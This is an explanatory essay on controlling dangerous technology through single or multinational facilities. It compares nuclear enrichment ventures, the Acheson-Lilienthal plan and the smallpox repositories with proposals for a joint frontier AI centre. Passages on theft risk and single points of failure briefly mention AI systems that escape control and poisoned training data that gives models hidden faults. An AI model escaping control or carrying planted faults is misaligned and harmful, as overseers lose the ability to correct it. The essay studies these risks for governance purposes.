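# Controlling dangerous technology from one centre or through multinational facilities

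## What is controlled, where it sits and who decides

International control means putting a dangerous material, machine or body of knowledge under an authority wider than one government or one company. Most experience with it comes from nuclear energy, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for a bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the most dangerous of these plants. The proposal failed, and governments have since tried smaller versions of it. For similar reasons, some researchers now want a joint international project to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

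In these cases, governments are trying to control a hazardous capability, which is the ability to cause mass harm or gain decisive power by holding a particular material, machine or body of knowledge. They can rarely act on the capability directly, but they can act on the facility, the physical place where people produce or keep it, such as an enrichment plant, a virus repository or a data centre.

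### Capabilities that depend on a place

Controlling the facilities helps only if nobody can obtain the capability without them. This is the case when the work needs a scarce input or a plant too large to build in secret, or when it produces signs that outsiders can detect.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946, a group of American officials and scientists argued that the properties of uranium made atomic energy easier to control. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, protection against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". Rich uranium deposits also seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the areas that a control body would have to survey. The group wanted to control thorium too.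 Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, but someone with a fair amount of uranium can use it to make more explosive material, so controlling it would compensate for any uranium that escaped control.

They claimed only that this would hold for "the next decade or two", and that caution was sensible. They also thought that people might never reproduce on Earth the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun, but American physicists exploded a fusion device in 1952. The device needed a uranium or plutonium bomb to set it off, so the argument about uranium still held, but a device that didn't need such a bomb might have undermined it.

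Enrichment is the step at which uranium becomes dangerous. Natural uranium has two main forms, and only the rarer one, uranium-235, splits readily enough to be useful. It makes up about 0.7 percent of the metal. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a weapon needs around 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and reaching reactor grade takes well over half of the separating work needed for weapon material. The early plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion) and were enormous. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, do the same work with between a twenty-fourth and a sixtieth of the energy. Uranium is as necessary as it was in 1946, but enrichment plants have become much easier to hide. A second route to a bomb is reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, which relies on more conventional industrial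 methods.

Frontier AI training, which produces the most capable models of the day, also depends on large plants. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, runs large amounts of text, code and other data through it, and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the output. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. Frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The intergovernmental *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* describes minerals, energy, computing power and chip-making as AI's "physical backbone". The US government already acts on that view. In November 2026 it began to require a US licence from any data centre in the world that provides large volumes of computing power from advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, according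 to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Chinese firms had been renting such power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Enrichment has no equivalent to this remote use, because the customer has to take delivery of the enriched uranium.

The larger difference is that an AI model can be stolen without anything going missing. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and compare the result with the records, but a model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. Control through a facility can therefore work on AI before and during training, but it is much less effective once a single copy has left the building. The controller can then still try to restrict the computers needed to run the model, but running a copy takes far fewer computers than training did.

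### Four questions about any facility

People who call a plant "international" may mean different things. How many sites there are, who owns them, who operates them and who can stop them are separate questions.

In practice, joint ownership and joint control do not always go together. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, first published in 1981, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman (2004) described Eurodif, a European enrichment company owned by France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Its only plant was in France, and the French ran it and alone held its barrier technology. The other members had shares, a claim on the fuel, and enough information to judge the decisions in which they had a part. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company, had almost the reverse arrangement by 1981. Each country owned 90 percent of the plant on its own soil, but none could take a significant step without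 the consent of the other two.

The power to stop a facility can be legal or physical. A member with a veto can forbid a shipment, but it may be unable to enforce that veto if another government controls the guards, the operators and the electricity supply.

The number of sites and the kind of authority together give four possible designs. "Authority" here means the right to make binding decisions for the facility, regardless of who owns its shares.

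| | National authority | Joint authority |
|---|---|---|
| **One site** | The reprocessing plant that West Germany planned at Gorleben | Eurodif's enrichment plant in France |
| **Several sites** | American companies' data centres, at home and abroad | Urenco's plants in Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands |

A single centre can be multinational, as Eurodif was, although it fits only weakly in the right-hand column because France kept so much for itself. Spreading sites across borders does not make them multinational. An American company that opens a data centre abroad adds a host country (the state on whose territory a facility stands). Both governments can then make demands of the company, but they have not agreed to decide anything jointly. In November 2026 President Trump threatened a heavy tax on American companies that build data centres abroad, arguing that China would take them.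 India TV's *'China will take all of them'* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. The threat was one government's attempt to decide where a whole industry puts its sites. A joint AI project could have one site or several, and its advocates need to say which.

### Joint authority and inspection

Scheinman noticed that people used "multinational" for everything from joint management of a plant to market-sharing between national plants, so he proposed a narrower definition. Three or more governments set up and jointly own an entity, and "national decisions regarding the entity are subordinate to group determination". The governments need not operate it jointly. From here on, "multinational facility" means one that meets this definition.

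A multinational facility differs from a national plant under inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civil nuclear sites, measure material and look for signs that some is missing. They do not decide how much the plant makes, who buys it or whether the plant runs. Scheinman described inspection as a way to detect misuse, and joint institutions as an attempt to control the material and technology themselves. In 2004 he also warned that a state can build enrichment plants openly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pass every inspection, and then leave under the treaty's withdrawal clause. A state that wanted to do this with a multinational facility would also have to take the plant from its co-owners, which makes the move politically harder. Whether it is also harder in practice depends on who is at the site.

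The definition concerns authority, and a facility can meet it while doing little for safety. Eurochemic, a joint European venture of the 1950s, was meant to teach its members reprocessing. It did this well, and closed in 1974 while facing competition from larger national plants in member countries. None of the European ventures that Scheinman examined required members to give up developing the technology at home.

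He also insisted that joint ownership of a plant achieves little if members can take away what it makes. His example was a reprocessing plant whose members take home the separated plutonium and use it as they see fit, subject only to inspection. Similarly, if several governments trained an AI model in a shared data centre and each left with a copy of the weights, they would have shared the cost of a hazardous capability and increased the number of governments that have it. For AI, controlling the weights probably matters more than controlling the data centre, because the weights are much easier to move.

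### Capture, and a case at its edge

Capture occurs when one party comes to use a shared facility for its own ends, against the agreed purpose. In host seizure, the host country takes physical possession of the facility by sending soldiers or locking the gate. In dominance, the strongest member captures the facility without force, through votes, contracts, technology that the others lack or gaps in the treaty. In capture from within, the directors, staff or contractors who run the facility use it for their own ends, and they may act against every member government at once.

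Eurodif offers a test of where the line falls. Each member received a share of the enriched uranium equal to its share of the investment. Italy had taken 23 percent, then found that its reactor programme was growing more slowly than planned, and still had to take and pay for fuel that it could not use. In the summer of 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed in principle to buy part of the Italian stake. Scheinman reports that this cut Italy's share to 16 percent and raised Cogema's from 42 to 51, which gave it majority control. (The figures do not quite tally, since seven points from Italy would bring Cogema only to 49.)

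Cogema's purchase of a majority was not capture, because the seller was a partner that wanted to sell and the company's purpose, to supply members with fuel in proportion to what they had put in, stayed the same. It would also not be capture if the French majority outvoted Belgium and Spain on when to replace some equipment, since losing votes is part of belonging to any organisation that decides by majority. But if the same majority voted to cut off Spain's fuel, or to enrich uranium to weapon grade for France, that would be capture in the form of dominance, even if the company's rules allowed the vote, because the facility would be used against its purpose.

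This answer has two difficulties. First, a majority that can rewrite the purpose could make any use of the plant conform to it. Uses therefore have to be judged against the purpose to which every member consented, and if the founders write that purpose loosely, later members will have little to appeal to. Second, the purchase plainly did change something. If votes follow shares, a partner that goes from 42 to 51 percent no longer needs an ally to carry a decision. Italy's sale removed a protection, even though nobody abused the result. Such losses are worth tracking separately from abuses, because by the time a majority misuses its position, the other members may have no vote left that could stop it.

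### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

Private companies hold the most capable AI systems, and American firms are ahead of Chinese ones. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising internal controls on their models, outside audits and an independent board committee to review the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Governments have agreed to less with each other. In September the US and China agreed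 to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The evidence for that agreement is largely his word, because the White House had published no account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace,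 fragile truce* appeared that week.

There are many sites, and companies own and operate most of them. The least settled question is who can stop them. An auditor under the accord can report a failure to a board committee, but the published commitments give no outsider the right to halt a training run. The US government can and does refuse licences. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the government's new AI unit, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has the task of keeping America ahead. The officials who follow up the accord therefore also have a stake in how fast the companies they are supposed to watch advance. Under the arrangement with China, the two governments share no property and neither has a vote on what the other builds, so it falls well short of Scheinman's definition. It also falls short of inspection, since neither government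 has announced that it will admit the other's inspectors.

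## The case for a single centre

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments build a single, highly secure international laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Only this laboratory could legally train AI models above a fixed size.

Advocates of a single centre argue that one site is easier to guard than many. They also argue that a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry, so it can stop when a system looks dangerous. Governments that pooled their money, chips and researchers could do more safety work. Cheating would also be easier to spot, because any large training run outside the centre would be a violation.

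Only some of these claims might hold for a given centre, and a lot depends on who belongs to it. An American centre would still have Chinese rivals. MAGIC would avoid rivals only if every capable country joined, and Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to address whether a worldwide ban was politically feasible.

### Fewer places to guard

Every site that holds a dangerous material or a set of model weights gives thieves another target. Suppose five sites each hold a copy of the same weights, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of a theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single site is safer from theft than the five only if its yearly risk is below that figure.

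If five sites each independently have a 2 percent chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10 percent a year. A single site could therefore be much more tempting to thieves than each of the five and still have a lower total risk. The difference matters more over time, because nobody can recover a model that a thief has copied. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 64 percent with five sites and 18 percent with one site at the same annual risk. The same arithmetic applies to accidents if each extra project brings its own chance of building a system that escapes control.

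Assuming that the companies' risks are independent makes the single centre look better than it is. If five companies all use the same flawed security software, a thief who can break into one can probably break into the rest. In the extreme case, where all five fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of a theft is only 2 percent, so a single centre is safer only if its own chance is below 2 percent, rather than below 9.6 percent.

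Hausenloy and colleagues would reduce the risk with computers that have no connection to the internet, strict background checks and a rule that scientists see only their own part of the work. They argued that secrets can be kept, citing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, and the US military hid its nature from the public until the bombs fell. But the project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

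In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expected a single Western project to have stronger security, all else being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money than any one company, and closer access to the government's own protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence agencies might attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready.

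They also doubted that a merged project would necessarily have less to protect. Merging reduces the number of separate security systems, but the number of staff and buildings depends on total size. If the merged project grew larger than the separate ones combined, thieves would have more employees to approach and more buildings to break into. The US government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. If that cut the risk at each of the five sites to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 2.5 percent, and a single centre would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that.

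Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and they could not tell which effect would be larger. They thought the balance might depend on the thief. A well-defended centre would shut out most criminals and weaker states, however much they wanted to get in, but China has the skill and money to try harder for a bigger prize. The same centre could therefore be far below the 9.6 percent threshold for a criminal gang and above it for a major intelligence service.

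### When the only site fails

Having several sites makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one weak site, but it makes the service harder to end, because an attacker has to disable every site. Suppose that each of the five sites has a 2 percent yearly chance of destruction, and that any one of them could provide the whole service. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion.

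| Yearly chance | Five independent sites | Five sites that fail together | One site |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft | 9.6% | 2% | 2% |
| Total loss of service | about 3 in a billion | 2% | 2% |

Real sites fall between the first two columns, since an earthquake is unlikely to hit all five but a war might. Even so, a single centre is a single point of failure, a component whose loss or corruption makes the whole system fail. This matters most if the members rely on the centre to stay ahead of anyone who breaks the ban, because they would have no backup if it were destroyed. The attacks on Iran's enrichment sites show that governments will bomb a facility they fear.

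Tampering with the only centre could be worse than destroying it, because the tampering may go unnoticed. If someone altered the centre's training data, every model it produced could have the same hidden fault. Several independent developers can test each other's models, and they have a commercial reason to publish what they find.

A centre could guard against the destruction of its weights by keeping sealed copies in other countries, but this would bring back the risk of theft, because each copy would be another target.

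### No rivals to race

Developers may cut corners on safety because they fear that a rival will finish first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

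Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on a similar problem. In this model each lab decides what share of its computers to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also delays the lab's profits and may hand a commercial prize to a faster rival. A lab will wait another month only if the wait removes enough danger, and Gan calls the amount it requires the lab's hurdle. For N labs the hurdle is

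Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the rate at which the lab discounts later profits (0.25 percent a month), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain (0.5 when there are three labs). The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The second term comes from the chance to take the prize from other labs. Three labs have a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month, nearly all of it due to the prize. With one lab, the second term disappears and the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent.

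In Gan's baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If one lab slows to that pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the chance is still 57 percent. Gan took the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the cases is more informative than any single figure. If the input is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

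These results favour ending the race, which need not mean merging the labs. One lab has the same hurdle as three labs under a common rule, so the rule would work as well as a merger if somebody could enforce it. A purely technical fix looks less promising. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

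Competition can also improve safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms generally invest more in safety when they compete on it than when they coordinate. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that rivalry can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long because each wants the others to test the risks first. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They also pointed out that government rules could slow a race between companies, and that teams inside a merged project might still compete. They expected a single project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

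Hadshar and Davidson found the effect on the race with China harder to judge, and could not say whether a single project would make it better or worse. They start from the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead has more room to slow down later. Putting all the West's chips into one project could lengthen the lead. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do it faster. A large government project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might even try to hold the project back by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

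Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agreed that centralising could extend an American project's lead and give it "more breathing room", but they still rated a national project as carrying a high risk of war and a high risk of losing control of the AI. They rated the risk of war under continued private development as medium. They rated the risk of misuse as high under private development but low under a national project, because fewer groups would get hold of the technology. These ratings are judgements, but they fit Hadshar and Davidson's suspicion that a single project does more against terrorists and minor thieves than against a great power.

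*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game with volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but if Chinese leaders reacted the same way to falling behind, a merger that made it safer for America to slow down would also make China more willing to take risks with safety.

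A centre that included China would avoid this problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes companies that want to slow down, or say they do, but fear that others would overtake them. It suggests that a unified global project could remove that fear. Such a project would also need coordination between governments on a perhaps unprecedented scale. The racing argument is therefore strongest for a global centre, which would also be the hardest kind to set up.

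### The freedom to slow down

A centre without rivals can pause its work, but only if its managers choose to. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC begin with models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe, and only then expand slowly. If the proof failed, work would stop until researchers made a breakthrough. But by the time a proof failed, member governments would have spent a great deal of money on the centre and its staff would have built careers there, so both groups would want results.

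*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a project under the US government could be set up so that it can be halted, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, work would stop unless developers made a convincing case that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model.

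These rules would work best in a project whose founders were willing to finish late. Hadshar and Davidson noted that if a government centralises to beat China, pausing becomes politically harder, even with a longer lead. A project founded for that purpose could therefore lose the advantage that the merger was supposed to bring.

The power to stop development also does not require a single producer. Hadshar and Davidson suggested that several developers could continue, each needing a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. *Taking control* (2023), which supports MAGIC, relies on a worldwide cap on computing power to keep the centre out of a race. With an effective cap, a few licensed laboratories would be just as safe from outside competition, though they would still need a common limit to stop them racing each other.

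### Pooled resources

Countries often share facilities for large scientific projects because of cost. Hausenloy and colleagues cited ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France that is too expensive and complex for any one country to replicate. Urenco's founders also seem to have partnered largely to share the burden of developing an enrichment plant, according to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a joint American and Russian study from the National Academies Press.

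Several companies can already pay for frontier AI, so cost alone does not justify a single centre. A better argument is that a developer with spare resources can work on safety without falling behind. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. Dziuda told UChicago News that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the rest so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities.

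A merger reduces the variety of research approaches somewhat. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that different research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They proposed an alternative network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would be harder to secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route to a single project. The US and its allies would form a partnership with private developers and direct the most advanced chips to it first. This would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one without banning private training, but it is expected to create more bureaucracy than a market would have.

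### Simpler detection

When many laboratories are allowed to train large models, an inspector who finds a big cluster of chips has to work out what its owners are doing with it. If only one laboratory is allowed to, finding such a training run anywhere else is enough to show a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal group similarly argued in 1946 that if only an international authority could lawfully run the dangerous atomic plants, the discovery of anyone else's plant would in itself be a warning.

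Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that cloud-computing companies block any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that governments keep a directory of advanced chips. They acknowledged that as algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less computing, so they proposed lowering the limit over time. Each reduction would ban more ordinary computing and leave inspectors with more and smaller sites to find.

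Detection does not strictly need a single centre either. Under the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that only those data centres received new chips. Dozens of sites might be legal, but a large cluster anywhere else would be a violation. Unlike under MAGIC, inspectors would also have to check that the legal sites stayed within their limits. Both schemes have to act early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters that could run it, and the paper warns that this may be too difficult.

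### The smallpox repositories

Governments have tried something close to this approach with smallpox virus. In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories held the virus. The last known natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, but in 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died after catching smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already pressing laboratories to give up their stocks, and her death strengthened its case. Some laboratories destroyed their virus, and others sent it to one of two authorised repositories. By 1984 only those two still held it, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a laboratory in Moscow. Russia moved the Moscow collection to the Vector institute in Siberia in 1994.

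Nobody has reported a smallpox case from a laboratory since Parker's. Having fewer places to guard probably helped, although scientists also had less reason to handle the virus after the disease disappeared.

The two smallpox repositories are national facilities under international oversight. The United States and Russia own, guard and run them. WHO teams inspect both sites for safety and security, normally every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposed research on live virus. Other laboratories may hold no more than a fifth of the virus's genome. WHO has no guards at either repository and cannot remove any of the virus.

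In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, recommended that the two hosts destroy their stocks by 30 June 1999. The hosts resisted, and the Assembly let them keep the virus temporarily for research on vaccines, tests and drugs. It has repeatedly put off the decision since, and the stocks still exist. The hosts make a serious argument that live virus may be needed to develop defences if somebody else has a hidden stock. Their refusal was not capture in the sense used here, because the Assembly accepted each delay. But the Assembly had little choice, because only the hosts could destroy the stocks. The members of a single AI centre would have the same problem if they voted to delete a model and the host disagreed.

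The record on detection is mixed. In July 2014 a US government scientist came across forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room in Bethesda, near Washington. Under the two-repository rule, the vials clearly should not have been there, but the rule had not helped anyone find them for three decades. More seriously, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. If he was right, one of the two authorised hosts was breaking the rules on a large scale while WHO approved its repository.

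Guarding the two freezers that hold the virus also offers less protection than it used to, because it would not stop someone from making the virus from purchased DNA. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered from a company.

### The Khan theft

Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is a standard example of a shared project leaking knowledge. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment site in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking designs and the names of suppliers with him. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network later sold centrifuge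 technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Multinational cooperation helped A. Q. Khan. German engineers had to share their centrifuge design with Dutch colleagues, so somebody had to translate it, and the job went to Khan, who worked for a subcontractor. A study from the National Academies Press warned that a sensitive plant with staff from many countries could leak technology unless its managers controlled access carefully. It also suggested a benefit, since foreign colleagues who work with the host's experts every day might notice if some of them left for a secret project.

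But joint ownership was only part of the cause. No partner government took the designs, and Khan got them through lax security at a contractor in one country. Purely national projects have the same weakness if they give contractors too much access. Los Alamos also suggests that a single guarded site would not have been enough. Fuchs had come there with a British team, so his spying could also be blamed on cooperation, but Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union too.

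Khan and the Los Alamos spies stole secrets without taking over a building. The risk depended on how many people could see the designs, and merging five AI companies could leave that number unchanged or even raise it. An estimate of theft risk should therefore count the people and firms with access as well as the sites. France's monopoly on Eurodif's barrier technology limited how many people had access, but it left the other members unable to run the plant without France.

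## Spreading plants among countries to keep a balance

If a country hosting a single shared centre sends in soldiers to seize it, that country gains the whole capability and the other members are left with none. To address this, the Acheson-Lilienthal group proposed in 1946 that the international body owning the dangerous atomic plants should put similar ones in several countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would then face other governments that could do the same.

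*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is the usual name for the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The department published it in March 1946 as a basis for public discussion, stating that it was not policy. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee responsible for the report. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the committee's panel of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the text.

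### Why the group gave up on inspection

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* unanimously rejected national promises backed by international inspection as the main safeguard against bomb-making. The group had started with this obvious plan, under which each country would build its own atomic plants and inspectors would check that it kept its promise not to make bombs.

One practical problem was that legal plants could also serve a bomb programme, so they needed close watching. The group cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The group doubted that good scientists would take a job that was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could miss a new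 process because they had never heard of it.

The group gave more weight to rivalry. If two hostile countries each own a plant they could convert to bomb-making, each has reason to fear that the other will convert first, and that fear gives it a motive to start a secret programme. Inspectors who question a country's officials and engineers every day make the suspicion worse. The group concluded that policing, however ingenious, could not succeed while nations did the dangerous work themselves.

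The Acheson-Lilienthal group was too pessimistic about inspection. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes from 2021, points out that today's rules let countries enrich uranium and separate plutonium under the kind of inspection the group thought could never work. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium under inspection without building a bomb. But North Korea accepted inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection seems to work mainly where governments have other reasons not to want the weapon, and the group was worried about governments that did want it.

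### What the authority would own

The group proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a monopoly of the dangerous work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* has a test for what counts as dangerous. Making a bomb involves three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. An activity is dangerous if it solves any one of these, or would do so after a slight alteration. On this test four activities were dangerous:

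- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the authority own the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits or control them through leases, and run the mines, refineries, production reactors and separation plants with an international staff. The authority would also do its own research on explosives, because only the best-informed body could tell when a discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. Its engineers could make its operations easier to audit, for example by choosing an enrichment process that was simple to monitor or by leaving a deposit unmined if it would be hard to monitor.

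Nations and companies could do the rest, including medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors and some power stations. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with other forms of the same element so that it still works in a reactor but is hard to use in a bomb. The group thought a country that diverted the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

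They had relied too heavily on denaturing. According to Nuclear Policy 101, their own scientific advisers issued a correction in April 1946. A country would probably need one to three years to build a plant that could remove the added material and process enough for a significant number of bombs. But if the country might already have such a plant, nobody should count on even one year.

The economics of this division of labour also caused trouble later. The authority's dangerous reactors, which would make plutonium fuel for the safe power stations, would also produce electricity, about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the stations they supplied. Roughly half of a large atomic power industry would therefore belong to the authority, and the countries that hosted its reactors would get the electricity.

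### Seizure as a warning

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not expect the authority to be able to defend its plants, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. It relied on strategic balance, which meant distributing facilities among countries so that none would gain supremacy by seizing those on its soil. The authority's charter would probably contain a plan for locating the plants and stockpiles. The choice of countries for production plants would depend on security, and each host could then choose the site within its borders that suited its economy. The authority would also keep stocks small and choose designs that were hard to convert to bomb-making.

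At the time, all the important plants were in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The group thought these countries would feel safer only once the authority ran similar plants on their soil.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says little about what the other host countries would do after a seizure, but it does say that a warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". The United States would therefore respond to one seizure with more seizures. Strategic balance would not save the authority, but it would determine how strong each country was after the authority collapsed. This fits one of the report's criteria, that a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other if the plan fails.

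The argument that nobody would gain from a seizure needs four premises:

1. Other governments learn of the seizure at once.
2. The plants in other countries are enough to match what the seizer took.
3. The hosts of those plants take them over and oppose the seizer.
4. Making weapons takes long enough for this response to matter.

An open seizure of a plant would be hard to miss, because the host would have to expel the foreign staff or stop them from reporting. A slow takeover would be harder to identify. The host could delay visas for foreign engineers, fill their posts with its own citizens, and station troops at the gate after a bomb threat. Each step has an innocent explanation, and other governments might argue for months about whether a seizure had happened. Secret preparations are even harder to detect. *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's top-secret review of American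 strategy, noted that as the Soviet stock of bomb material grew, so did the amount that Moscow could hide from a control agency. If a country already has hidden material when it seizes a plant, the seizure warns other governments only late in its programme.

Two countries with identical reactors may be years apart in their ability to make bombs, because they also need weapon designers, workshops and people who have made bombs before. In 1946 most of those people were American. A country that seized the plants on its territory could use ordinary bombers to destroy its neighbours' plants. A country without a plant gets no direct protection from the balance, so it has to hope that a friendly country that has one will defend it.

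The argument assumes that other hosts would respond to a seizure. The group wrote that nations could act "alone or in concert", so not every host has to respond, and a single host of equal strength can match the seizer. But a host that responds by taking over its own plant ends the treaty and frightens its neighbours, so it might hesitate, especially if the seizer claims to want only a few bombs for defence. Nuclear Policy 101 describes the scheme as relying heavily on governments' willingness to go to war. The assumption fails completely if another host takes the seizer's side.

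The group thought that a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that such a country might have one bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, though he assumed that nobody would start a war with one bomb. By 1950 the National Security Council expected the delay to be shorter than the 1946 estimates, because the Soviet Union had learned to make the weapon. Its officials thought that a long delay would require destroying every plant that could make large amounts of bomb material. This is a problem for the whole idea of a balance, because the kind of plant that the other host countries need to respond quickly also lets the seizing country start quickly.

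### Four hosts and a seizure

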